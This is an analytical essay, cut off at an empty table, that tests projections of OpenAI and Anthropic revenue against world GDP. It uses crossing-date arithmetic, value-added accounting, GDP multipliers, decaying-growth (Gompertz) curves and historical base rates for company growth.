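At 3x annual growth, a tenfold error in revenue moves the crossing by 2.2 years. Lowering the multiple from 3x to 2x delays it by 4.1 years, and lowering it from 10x to 2x delays it by 7.6 years. The growth multiple matters more because an error in it compounds every year, while an error in starting revenue counts only once. If revenue were 10% higher than reported, the 3x crossing would come about a month sooner. If growth were 10% higher, at 3.3x, it would come six and a half months sooner. Disputes over gross and net accounting therefore make almost no difference to the crossing date.

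A narrow interval for the growth rate gives little assurance about the crossing date. If the combined run rate grows at either end of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI, 3.3x or 3.6x, the crossing dates differ by only five months. But the 2.2x growth in OpenAI's reported budget puts the crossing 3.4 years later than the central estimate of 3.4x does.

Faster GDP growth would delay the crossing only slightly. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which AI does nearly all knowledge work and US GDP grows 15% a year. If the whole world economy grew that fast in money terms, starting now, revenue that triples every year would take 7.2 years to reach world GDP instead of 6.5.

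### Published versions

Forecasters have published several versions of this calculation, with different starting points and targets. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from revenue of about $20 billion and growth of 4.1x a year, both taken from Epoch AI's data, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is a 5,000-fold increase, which takes ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.0 years at that growth rate. The $100 trillion target is a fixed round number. If world GDP grows 5% a year, revenue passes world GDP in spring 2032. The $20 billion starting point was also too low, because the combined run rate was about $30 billion by the end of 2025. Starting from the higher figure would have brought the crossing forward by less than four months.

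The AI Futures Project called the exercise somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. It still gave the result some weight, but preferred to extrapolate measures of what AI systems can do. It wrote that revenue trends "change all the time" and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can.

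You and Bye's August 2026 estimate of "about six years" is shorter than 6.5 years mainly because they used the current size of the world economy as the target and rounded 3x a year to tenfold every two years. Their nearer milestones are more credible. World GDP currently grows by about $6 trillion a year. Revenue that starts at $130 billion and triples every year passes that amount in mid-2030, three years before it passes world GDP, and passes $10 trillion at the end of 2030. You and Bye write that a new industry of more than $10 trillion would have a dramatic effect on the world, regardless of exactly how its revenue related to GDP.

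Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has had to decide how much money to commit based on such a projection. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him early in 2026 why Anthropic was not buying more computing capacity. Amodei had already said that the company had grown about 10x a year since 2023, and added that "that curve can't go on forever. The GDP is only so large." He expected growth to slow somewhat during 2026 but to stay fast even as revenue approached the size of the whole economy.

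Amodei calculated that growth of 10x a year would take Anthropic's revenue from $10 billion to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Companies have to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, so Anthropic would need to commit to about $1 trillion a year of computing before knowing whether it would earn that much. If revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Growth of 5x a year would bring revenue to only $250 billion. Anthropic bought enough computing for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds" and accepted that it could not meet all the demand if revenue grew 10x a year.

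Amodei still finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have to grow their combined revenue about 2.5x a year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029. Amodei has reasons to sound optimistic, so his refusal to buy enough compute for 10x annual growth is better evidence of what he believes than his prediction.

### A poor forecast and a useful limit

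Few people who publish constant-growth projections defend them as forecasts. You and Bye do not defend theirs this way, and Epoch AI called extending recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues" when it published its early-2026 fits.

The calculation works better as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that revenue triples every year, that world GDP grows 5% a year, and that two companies cannot sell more than the whole world produces. At least one of these assumptions must fail by mid-2033. The third is less exact than it looks, because revenue and GDP measure different things. The conclusion does not depend on any view about AI, and the date changes little with starting revenue. Even if the companies' true revenue were a tenth of the reported figure, the contradiction would arrive in 2035.

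Turned around, the crossing formula gives the highest average growth that avoids a crossing within T years:

m = (1 + g) × (G/R)^(1/T).

Average growth can be at most about 2.1x a year over ten years, or about 1.5x over twenty. If the two companies' revenue can never exceed a tenth of world GDP, the ten-year limit falls to about 1.7x. These limits apply only to the average, so they don't determine when growth slows. Revenue could triple for five more years, reach about $32 trillion and then stop growing, or growth could drop below 2x next year.

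Revenue growth would have to slow even in a reshaped economy, although You and Bye present the two as alternatives. Amodei thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10% to 20% a year, but has ruled out 300%. If world GDP grew 20% a year, the 3x line would still cross it in mid-2034, a year later than at 5%. A transformed economy raises the level at which revenue growth has to slow, but that growth must still eventually fall towards the growth rate of the economy.

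### Whether a trend without a cause predicts anything

Stefan Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, trusts the trend more. He argues that plausible extensions of revenue growth may be the best direct evidence that AI will make up a large part of the economy by the mid-2030s. He says customers who use AI every day are unlikely to be wrong about its value to them. He thinks the burden of proof is now on people who expect growth to slow dramatically.

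Yarrow Bouchard objected in the comments that a trend predicts nothing unless someone can explain what causes it and why the cause will persist. If we extended the trend of an accelerating car, it would eventually pass the speed of light. Tesla and online software companies also grew very fast for years, and extending that growth indefinitely would have given them the entire world economy. Nobody expected that, because people understood what would stop the growth. Bouchard added that AI revenue so far is equally compatible with an investment bubble, or with narrow uses of AI that pay well and lead no further.

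Workforce growth at the same companies supports the objection. *trends in economic inputs to ai*, a 2025 forum post, extended that growth to 2033, when Anthropic would have 9.4 million employees, more than the entire US technology industry, and OpenAI would have 180,000. The Anthropic figure is implausible, but it comes from the same method as the revenue projections.

The objection is strongest against long projections. Even without a full causal account, a trend that has lasted several years is some evidence about the next year or two. For its capability trend, the AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb inspired by Lindy's law and guesses that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The combined run rate has at least tripled each year for about three years, so under this rule tripling would continue until the end of 2029. Revenue would then be about $3.5 trillion,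 or 2.4% of world GDP. To reach world GDP, revenue would have to keep tripling for more than twice as long as the rule predicts. Schubert's burden of proof seems fair for the next couple of years, but by the early 2030s the burden is on those who expect tripling to continue.

Supporters of extrapolation reply that growth slowed in earlier sectors because each served a limited set of needs, and customers eventually had enough cars or accounting software. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI could be the exception because in principle it can do everything. If it can eventually do any work that people do, its market is the whole economy.

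*Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously*, a 2026 forum post, presents an argument that depends heavily on constant growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown 10x a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025. The post guesses that the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrives. If growth continues at 10x, AGI would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The poster thought that revenue growth would probably slow. One reply gave as a reason that Anthropic's computing capacity would only roughly triple each year, so revenue could grow 10x only if the company earned over three times as much from each unit of computing as it had the year before.

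Another commenter compared the argument to extrapolating the growth of a puppy that has doubled in size over a few weeks. On that trend it will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of children's books, and since only a mutant super-puppy could do that, the puppy must be one. The reply was that puppies are known to stop growing, while AI has an obvious route to automating the whole economy. The commenter accepted this but still considered the reasoning circular, because if only AGI could earn a company $10 trillion a year, any reason to expect that revenue is already a reason to expect AGI, and the revenue trend adds no evidence.

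The commenter is right about future revenue, because a prediction cannot be evidence for itself. But revenue that customers have already paid is some evidence. It could have levelled off at $10 billion and didn't, which is somewhat more likely if AI can do a wide range of work than if it is close to its limits. Josh You drew a similar conclusion in a comment on Schubert's post. He thought Anthropic's growth in 2026 ruled out AI being merely another advance on the scale of smartphones or the internet, whose leading companies came to earn about $1 trillion a year, though it did not prove that AI would soon transform the economy. "Rule out" is too strong for companies that were then earning less than a tenth of that, but it is sensible to update in that direction.

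The reply about AI's range explains why the market might be large enough for revenue to keep growing, but not why revenue would grow so fast. An AI that could eventually do any job might still take thirty years to spread through the economy, and revenue would then grow far more slowly than 3x a year. A causal account would have to explain why spending triples each year instead of doubling, a difference that by itself moves the crossing date from 2033 to 2037.

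## What a comparison of revenue with GDP can show

Two companies' combined revenue could in principle exceed world GDP. Revenue counts sales while GDP counts value added, and the same dollar of value can pass through several firms' sales before it reaches a final customer. The argument that constant growth must end by 2033 ignores this, but correcting for the repeated counting moves the date when projected revenue passes GDP by less than a year. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that it assumes GDP stays on a fixed path while AI revenue grows a thousandfold.

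### Sales and value added

Suppose an AI lab sells $10 of model use to a software firm, which builds it into a product it sells for $30. To run the model, the lab rents $4 of computing from a cloud provider. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the cloud provider buys nothing.

| Firm | Sales | Bought from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| AI lab | $10 | $4 | $6 |
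| Software firm | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| Total | $44 | $14 | $30 |

The three firms' sales total $44, but GDP rises by only $30, the price of the product the customer bought. The other $14 is double counting, because the lab's price already includes the cloud provider's $4 and the software firm's price includes the lab's $10. In a longer chain, the same money is counted more times. If the customer is an accounting firm that includes the $30 in an $80 bill to its own client, total sales rise to $124 and the addition to GDP rises to $80, and the cloud provider's $4 is counted four times in total sales.

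BEA, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, calls an industry's total sales its *gross output*. Because of the double counting, a whole economy's gross output is larger than its GDP, and much larger in the United States. *What is Gross Output?*, a page on a website that promotes the measure, gives $41.8 trillion of gross output against $23.2 trillion of GDP for the third quarter of 2021, a ratio of 1.8. A staff analysis by the Joint Economic Committee Republicans (2014) in Congress put gross output at "nearly double GDP". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry*, US private industries' sales averaged an annual rate of $47.3 trillion over the last three quarters of 2025. GDP that year, excluding changes in inventories, was about $30.7 trillion according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross domestic product*. The ratio is 1.5, even though the numerator excludes government output. All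 of these ratios understate total sales relative to GDP, because BEA counts only the margins of shops and wholesalers, not the cost of the goods they resell.

A company's revenue can far exceed its value added, as Anthropic's accounts show. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to Financial Express, its compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same months of 2025, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Its value added was therefore at most $14.5 billion, or 43% of revenue. The true share is probably lower, because partner fees and marketing equaled a further 19% of revenue in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and some of that money also went to other firms.

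A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, the same subtraction gives a negative number, because Anthropic earned $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on computing. Official statistics would show higher value added in both years, because they treat a company's own research as an investment that it produces for itself. By either measure, value added has grown even faster than revenue, so a projection of revenue cannot serve as a projection of value added.

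Measuring value added avoids the dispute over gross and net accounting, because both methods give the same figure. On a $100 cloud sale with a $16 fee, the lab's value added is $84.

In a supply chain that runs in one direction, no firm's revenue can exceed the value of the final product, as long as no firm further along sells at a loss. In such a chain, AI revenue could equal GDP only if every firm that used AI added no value of its own. But money can also circulate, because AI companies can sell to their own suppliers. In a hypothetical economy with a GDP of $100, for example, AI companies might sell $30 of services to their suppliers and $70 to everyone else.

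| | Sales | Bought from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Chipmakers and data centres | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| All other firms | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Total | $260 | $160 | $100 |

AI companies' revenue could equal GDP even if they produced only 40% of it. If more money circulated between companies, AI revenue could exceed GDP. This is arithmetically possible, but the economy would be very different from today's, with ordinary firms spending 70 cents of every dollar they took in on AI.

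World GDP is a strict limit on the companies' value added, since two companies cannot produce more than all of GDP. If value added stayed at 43% of revenue for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and revenue tripled every year, their value added would reach world GDP in spring 2034, less than ten months after their revenue did. The delay would be short because, at that growth rate, value added would more than double in ten months.

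People make the naive comparison for other companies too. In 2025 the blogger Philip Greenspun asked ChatGPT when Nvidia's revenue would pass US GDP. The answer was about 2036, with a warning that the calculation compared one company's revenue with a country's value added. Nvidia also sells worldwide, so its revenue could pass a single country's GDP without contradiction. Adding Nvidia's revenue to the labs' would count some money twice, because part of what labs pay for computing eventually goes to Nvidia.

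### How much GDP comes with each dollar of revenue

AI companies' own output is only part of what AI adds to GDP, because their customers also produce more. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 for Claude and completes $5,000 more work with the same staff. GDP rises by $5,000. Anthropic's *value capture*, the share of the value created by AI that the developer collects as revenue, is one fifth.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt turned a revenue projection into a GDP projection by assuming how much of the value AI creates goes to AI companies. He was replying to Ege Erdil's essay for Epoch AI, which compared Nvidia's revenue with the world's wages for jobs that people can do remotely, about $20 trillion a year. Greenblatt projected when AI would add a fifth of US GDP, or about $6 trillion. He guessed that AI might raise GDP by ten times what AI companies earn, so they would need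 US revenue of $600 billion. He put their 2025 revenue at about $20 billion, half of it from the United States. Growing from $10 billion to $600 billion takes 3.7 years if revenue triples each year, which gave a date of early or mid-2029. Most of the revenue would come in the last year, and he estimated that the US economy would by then be growing about 10% a year.

Greenblatt thought the multiplier might be closer to 3 or 5, which he estimated would add about a year. The table repeats the calculation for each multiplier, first from his starting point and then from US revenue of $65 billion at the end of 2026, which is half the combined run rate.

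| GDP gain per $1 of revenue | Value capture | US revenue needed | Years from $10 billion | Date from $65 billion at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10% | $0.6 trillion | 3.7 | January 2029 |
| $5 | 20% | $1.2 trillion | 4.4 | August 2029 |
| $3 | 33% | $2 trillion | 4.8 | February 2030 |
| $1 | 100% | $6 trillion | 5.8 | February 2031 |

Revenue has kept up with Greenblatt's extrapolation, so the newer starting point gives nearly the same date as the original. Allowing for growth in US GDP adds two or three months to each date.

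Some AI revenue only replaces other spending. If a company cancels a $1,000 software subscription and spends the money on Claude to get the same work done, GDP does not change. The people who made the old software may later produce something else, but that takes time. If all AI revenue were of this kind, continued tripling of revenue would bring the labs' US sales to a fifth of US GDP by early 2031 without making the economy any larger than it would have been anyway.

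The multiplier of ten was a guess, and it fits 2026 badly. If half of the two companies' sales are in the United States, their US revenue rose by about $50 billion over the year. Ten times that is $500 billion, or about 1.6% of US GDP. After inflation, US GDP grew at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the second quarter, according to BEA, so AI would have to account for all of the country's growth, which is hard to believe. A multiplier of 3 would put AI's contribution at about half a percentage point. The test is rough, because customers may take years to get the full benefit of what they buy, and GDP leaves out some of the value, including most of what people gain from using Claude for free. Tom's Hardware estimates that this free use cost Anthropic up to $640 million in the first half of 2026.

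Greenblatt does not much like extrapolating revenue to predict when AI will have large economic effects. He expected growth to slow, perhaps because AI progress would stall or chip factories would run out of capacity around 2029. He gave roughly a 35% chance that revenue would keep growing at least exponentially until it passed $600 billion and AI's effect reached a fifth of US GDP, all before 2030. In his view, the extrapolation mainly shows that very large changes within four years are plausible, and it is only weak evidence against much later dates.

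### GDP as a moving target

If AI adds trillions of dollars to GDP, revenue must grow more to equal it. This delays the point at which the two are equal by a short time if revenue triples every year, and by longer if it doubles.

| World GDP growth | Crossing if revenue grows 3x | Crossing if revenue grows 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 years (July 2033) | 10.6 years (August 2037) |
| 10% | 6.8 years (November 2033) | 11.5 years (June 2038) |
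| 20% | 7.5 years (June 2034) | 13.4 years (June 2040) |
| 30% | 8.2 years (March 2035) | 15.9 years (December 2042) |

World GDP at the crossing would also be very different. It would be about $170 trillion in mid-2033 with 5% growth, or about $490 trillion a year later with 20% growth.

Nominal GDP also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the second quarter of 2026, US GDP rose at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars, mostly because prices rose. If world GDP grew 8% a year instead of 5%, revenue that triples every year would overtake it about two months later.

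These projections still treat GDP growth as unrelated to AI revenue. Greenblatt's multiplier connects them. Let B be what GDP would have been without AI, R the labs' revenue, and k the GDP gained per dollar of revenue. Then GDP is B + kR, and revenue as a share of GDP is

R / (B + kR).

As R grows, revenue's share of GDP approaches 1/k. If each dollar of revenue comes with $10 of extra GDP (k = 10), revenue can never exceed a tenth of GDP. For any k of 1 or more, revenue never overtakes GDP, and economic growth becomes explosive instead. The next table assumes that the combined run rate triples every year from $130 billion and that world GDP would grow 5% a year without AI.

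| GDP gain per $1 of revenue | World growth in 2028 | In 2029 | In 2030 | Revenue as share of GDP, end of 2030 | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.0% | no limit |
| $1 | 6% | 7% | 10% | 6.5% | 100% |
| $3 | 7% | 10% | 18% | 5.8% | 33% |
| $5 | 8% | 13% | 26% | 5.2% | 20% |
| $10 | 11% | 21% | 44% | 4.1% | 10% |

The more value AI creates per dollar of revenue, the sooner continued tripling of revenue leads to an extraordinary outcome. With a multiplier of ten, the trend becomes hard to sustain in 2029 or 2030, several years before the crossing date in the simple comparison. The multiplier would probably fall over time, because customers tend to start with the most valuable uses.

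Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined "explosive growth" as world output growing more than 30% a year. Output per person in the richest economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900. Davidson based the case for a sharp break on earlier history. For thousands of years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began having fewer children. If AI systems can replace human workers, extra output could buy more AI systems and restart the loop. The main obstacle is that a few tasks that nobody can automate might hold back everything else. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible.

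### How much growth forecasters expect

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of how AI will affect growth. In twelve, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two are far higher, at 18% and about 30% a year. Some of the forecasts are for GDP and others for productivity, but that explains very little of the gap.

The lowest estimate of AI's productivity gain comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024. He estimated that AI affects about 20% of work tasks in the United States and that companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also estimated that automation saves about 27% of the labour cost of each task, and that labour is a little over half of the total cost. Multiplying these shares gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

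A 0.7% addition to US GDP is worth about $220 billion a year. The two labs' US revenue would pass that figure in early 2028 if it tripled annually. This would not refute Acemoglu's estimate, because AI can bring in a lot of revenue with little gain in output if it replaces workers at nearly the same cost. But his estimate would be too low unless customers were getting very little value beyond what they paid.

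At the high end, Epoch AI's GATE model predicts that the world economy will grow 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings. In the model, more computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. Erdil, its lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The model also puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at about $25 trillion, roughly 65 times the total capital spending of the five largest US technology companies that year. It seems more likely that the model exaggerates the payoff than that investors are far too cautious.

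Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, tried to infer growth from that spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They reason that companies would not spend so much unless they expected the investment to pay for itself, and they calculate how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending.

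In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. AI equipment wears out in about four years, so if the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced what wore out, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested $2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor m, this money has to enlarge the stock by the same factor and replace a quarter of it each year, at the old size in the first year and the new size in the next three:

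2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m).

Solving this gives m ≈ 2.7. A single jump of that size would raise US GDP by about 5% by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
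| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | 8.3 points |

Only the top row comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% chances because they express the greatest possible uncertainty. Even the 5% depends on managers being right. They may be caught up in a bubble, like the companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or each may be investing as if it will win a market that they have to share.

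The method also depends partly on revenue projections. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon in part on computing that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to use, and the labs made those agreements because they expected their revenue to grow. The model's "AI sector" is much larger than the labs, at about 3% of output even before the boom, so its projected share is not an estimate of OpenAI and Anthropic's share.

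### Falling prices

AI's share of GDP can shrink even as people use more AI. Spending is price times quantity, so whether it rises or falls depends on how much use grows when prices fall. The *price elasticity of demand* is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a task falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises 32-fold and spending about triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises only about threefold and spending falls by two-thirds.

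Demand for AI has so far looked like the first case. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and the company's run rate still rose in October. Better models also attract customers without a price cut, so this is not a clean measure of elasticity. Use has to grow fivefold for revenue to triple when the price falls by 40%.

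Elasticity may fall as AI spreads, because only the things AI does well become cheap. Cunningham quotes economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, who include this effect in their forecast. Sectors where productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of GDP, which reduces the gain from the fast-growing ones. If AI makes legal research almost free but court hearings still need people, clients will pay mostly for hearings. The labs could then be doing most of the research for the world's law firms while earning a small part of what those firms charge.

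## Projecting with a growth rate that declines

Fast-growing industries usually slow down in stages. You and Bye would normally expect the AI labs' growth to fall from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50%, and then to the 20% to 30% at which the largest technology companies grow. By then the labs would have made the easiest technical improvements, their products would have matured and adoption would be nearing saturation.

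If each stage lasts a year, the combined run rate goes from $130 billion to $390 billion at the end of 2027, $780 billion at the end of 2028 and $1.17 trillion at the end of 2029. Growth of 25% in the last year then brings it to $1.46 trillion at the end of 2030. That would be about 1% of world GDP and about a seventh of what constant tripling gives. If growth then stayed at 25%, revenue would not match world GDP until 2057.

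You and Bye don't say how long each stage should last, and the result depends heavily on those lengths. If the 3x and 2x stages lasted two years each, revenue would reach $4.7 trillion at the end of 2030.

### A growth rate that halves at regular intervals

The growth-decay model replaces the stages with a smooth decline, which one number describes: the growth half-life. Let g₀ be the continuous growth rate now, which is 1.10 for revenue that is tripling, and suppose the rate falls by the same proportion every year. After t years it is

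g(t) = g₀ × e^(−kt),

where k is ln 2 divided by the half-life. A two-year half-life gives k = 0.35.

Because continuous growth rates add up over time, the total rise in the logarithm of revenue is the area under this falling curve:

ln(R/R₀) = (g₀/k) × (1 − e^(−kt)).

Taking exponentials of both sides gives revenue:

R = R₀ × exp[(g₀/k) × (1 − e^(−kt))].

Statisticians call this the Gompertz curve. As t increases, e^(−kt) shrinks towards zero and revenue approaches R₀ × exp(g₀/k), so a growth rate that keeps halving implies a ceiling even though the forecaster never chose one. The remaining growth equals 1/k more years at the current pace. If the growth rate halves every two years, that is 2.9 more years of annual tripling, which multiplies revenue by 24 and puts the ceiling at $3.1 trillion.

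The table gives the combined run rate at the end of each year in trillions of dollars. The last row uses a slower kind of fade, explained below.

| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2036 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of one year, then 25% a year | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 5.6 | none |
| Half-life of one year | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Half-life of two years | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
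| Half-life of three years | 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 2.29 | 9.4 | 15 |
| Rate of g₀/(1 + 0.5t) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.45 | 6.7 | none |

Revenue grows less than 3x in 2027 on every smooth path because the growth rate starts falling immediately from 3x a year. With a two-year half-life, revenue grows 2.5x in 2027, 1.9x in 2028, 1.6x in 2029 and 1.4x in 2030. The staged path grows faster at first and slower later, and its revenue at the end of 2030 is within 5% of revenue on the two-year half-life path.

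The ceiling is far more sensitive to the half-life than the 2030 figure is. Each extra year of half-life multiplies the ceiling by 4.9. Going from one year to three raises 2030 revenue fourfold and the ceiling 24-fold, so a forecaster can have a reasonable idea of 2030 revenue and almost no idea where revenue will level off. The starting growth rate also affects both figures. With a two-year half-life, starting at 2.4x instead of 3x lowers 2030 revenue to about $0.9 trillion and the ceiling to $1.6 trillion. Starting at 4x raises them to $2.6 trillion and $7.1 trillion.

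For revenue to level off at today's world GDP of $124 trillion, the growth rate would need a half-life of about 4.3 years. Revenue would still never catch up with GDP, which would have grown in the meantime. For revenue to catch up with a world economy growing 5% a year, the half-life would have to be about 5.3 years, and the two would meet around 2050.

The Gompertz curve's growth rate falls to zero, while even a mature industry normally grows roughly as fast as the economy. With a two-year half-life, revenue as a share of world GDP would peak at about 1.4% in 2035 and then fall every year. Letting the growth rate decline towards 5% instead of zero fixes this. Revenue in 2030 barely changes, at about $1.5 trillion, but in the long run it settles at about 2.2% of world GDP and has no fixed dollar ceiling.

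### Growth that fades more and more slowly

A growth rate can also keep falling without ever implying a ceiling. Suppose that it is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + ct).

The area under this curve is (g₀/c) × ln(1 + ct), so revenue is

R = R₀ × (1 + ct)^(g₀/c),

which increases without limit. With c = 0.5, the growth rate halves in the first two years, exactly as it does with a two-year half-life. The next halving takes four years, and the one after that takes eight.

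The two projections are close in 2030, at $1.45 trillion with the slower fade and $1.40 trillion with the two-year half-life. That gap is well within the uncertainty of the revenue figures, so forecasters probably won't be able to tell before then which curve is right. Ten years out, the slower fade gives $6.7 trillion and the two-year half-life gives $2.8 trillion, because revenue is still growing 20% a year on the first path and 3.5% on the second.

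Revenue has no ceiling on this path, but it never overtakes world GDP. Its growth rate drops below 5% after 43 years, when revenue is about 12% of world GDP, and its share of GDP shrinks from then on.

### How quickly other companies have slowed

Growth above 100% a year is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue, according to You and Bye. They quote Exponential View's observation that growth at software companies usually spikes, then levels off within a year or two of the product catching on.

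Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found only four US companies in fifty years that went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in annual revenue in three years: the vaccine maker Moderna, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Of these, only Google later reached $100 billion. Seven US companies grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median growth over those years was 1.3x a year. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did it in five years.

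Epoch AI also looked for companies that more than doubled their revenue in a single year from above $10 billion. Nvidia did it twice in a row, starting from about $28 billion. Gilead Sciences did it once with a hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere once when gas prices jumped, but revenue at both then flattened and fell over the next two years. Epoch AI may have missed some examples, because it had no complete database of company revenues and relied largely on asking AI models and spot-checking the answers.

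Google's revenue allows a rough test of the two kinds of fade. It was doubling each year when it first reached $10 billion, and ten years later it was $100 billion. In a Gompertz curve fitted to those points, the growth rate halves about every two and a half years and revenue levels off at about $116 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, three times that ceiling. The slower fade, fitted to the same points, gives about $200 billion for 2024, which is also too low but closer. One company proves little, and Google found new businesses along the way.

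*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016), a collection of statistics for investors, uses larger samples. It measures sales growth after inflation for the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value in each year from 1950, including companies that no longer exist. The table gives the share of companies whose sales grew by more than 45% a year over different periods.

| Sales at the start | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
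|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $4.5 billion to $7 billion | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| $12 billion to $25 billion | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Larger companies grow more slowly, and their growth rates vary less. Mauboussin and colleagues use Tesla as an example. In early 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion, though no company of that size had managed more than 35%. Musk's target implied sales of about $346 billion in 2025, but Tesla reached about $100 billion.

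Anthropic's run rate is well above $50 billion and OpenAI's is about $50 billion. Even the slowest path in the projections above, with a one-year half-life, has their combined revenue growth averaging 59% a year for three years, which essentially no company of that size has achieved. Lowering the three-year average to 45% would take a half-life of nine months, and revenue would then never exceed about $430 billion. A forecaster who chooses a half-life of one to three years is therefore assuming that AI companies will be an exception, and the choice within that range only determines how large an exception.

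In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) followed US listed companies from 1951 onwards and found that only about 10% grew faster than 18% a year over ten years. They expected this, since high profits attract competitors. Past earnings growth barely predicted future growth, but sales growth showed some persistence. This favours projecting revenue growth that declines gradually rather than returning suddenly to the average. They measured growth per share with dividends reinvested and included only companies that survived, and both choices make growth look faster than it was.

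*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) applies the method to OpenAI. In autumn 2025 the company projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year for five years. The paper compares this with 18,897 five-year records of US public companies that started with $2 billion to $5 billion of sales. Average growth was 7% a year, and none of the companies grew as fast as OpenAI projected. OpenAI also projected $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 73% a year from its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. None of the almost 3,700 records for companies of that size had growth that fast.

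Mauboussin and Callahan started from a small positive probability because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Standard rules gave a value below 0.1%, which they then raised because ChatGPT had spread so quickly and OpenAI's revenue had grown about 250% in 2025. Their starting value is probably too low, because the 18,897 records come from only 2,229 companies and overlapping five-year periods of the same company are nearly the same observation. One of their rules divides three by the sample size, which gives 0.016% for 18,897 records but 0.13% for 2,229 companies.

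Anthropic has since come close to breaking the record. Its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion puts it in the same size class, and growth of 108% a year would take it to about $179 billion in 2030. Analysts expect $54.6 billion for 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, and growth of about 35% a year after that would be enough to reach $179 billion. The base rates remain good evidence that growth fades with size, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly it fades from 3x at a run rate of $130 billion, because no company in the samples has grown that fast at that size.

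### What the companies and their banks project

The companies' own plans all assume declining growth, and each one implies a half-life for the growth rate, calculated by comparing the continuous growth rates in the plan's first and last years. The revenue column shows calendar-year revenue in billions of dollars, not run rates.

| Projection | Revenue | Yearly growth | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
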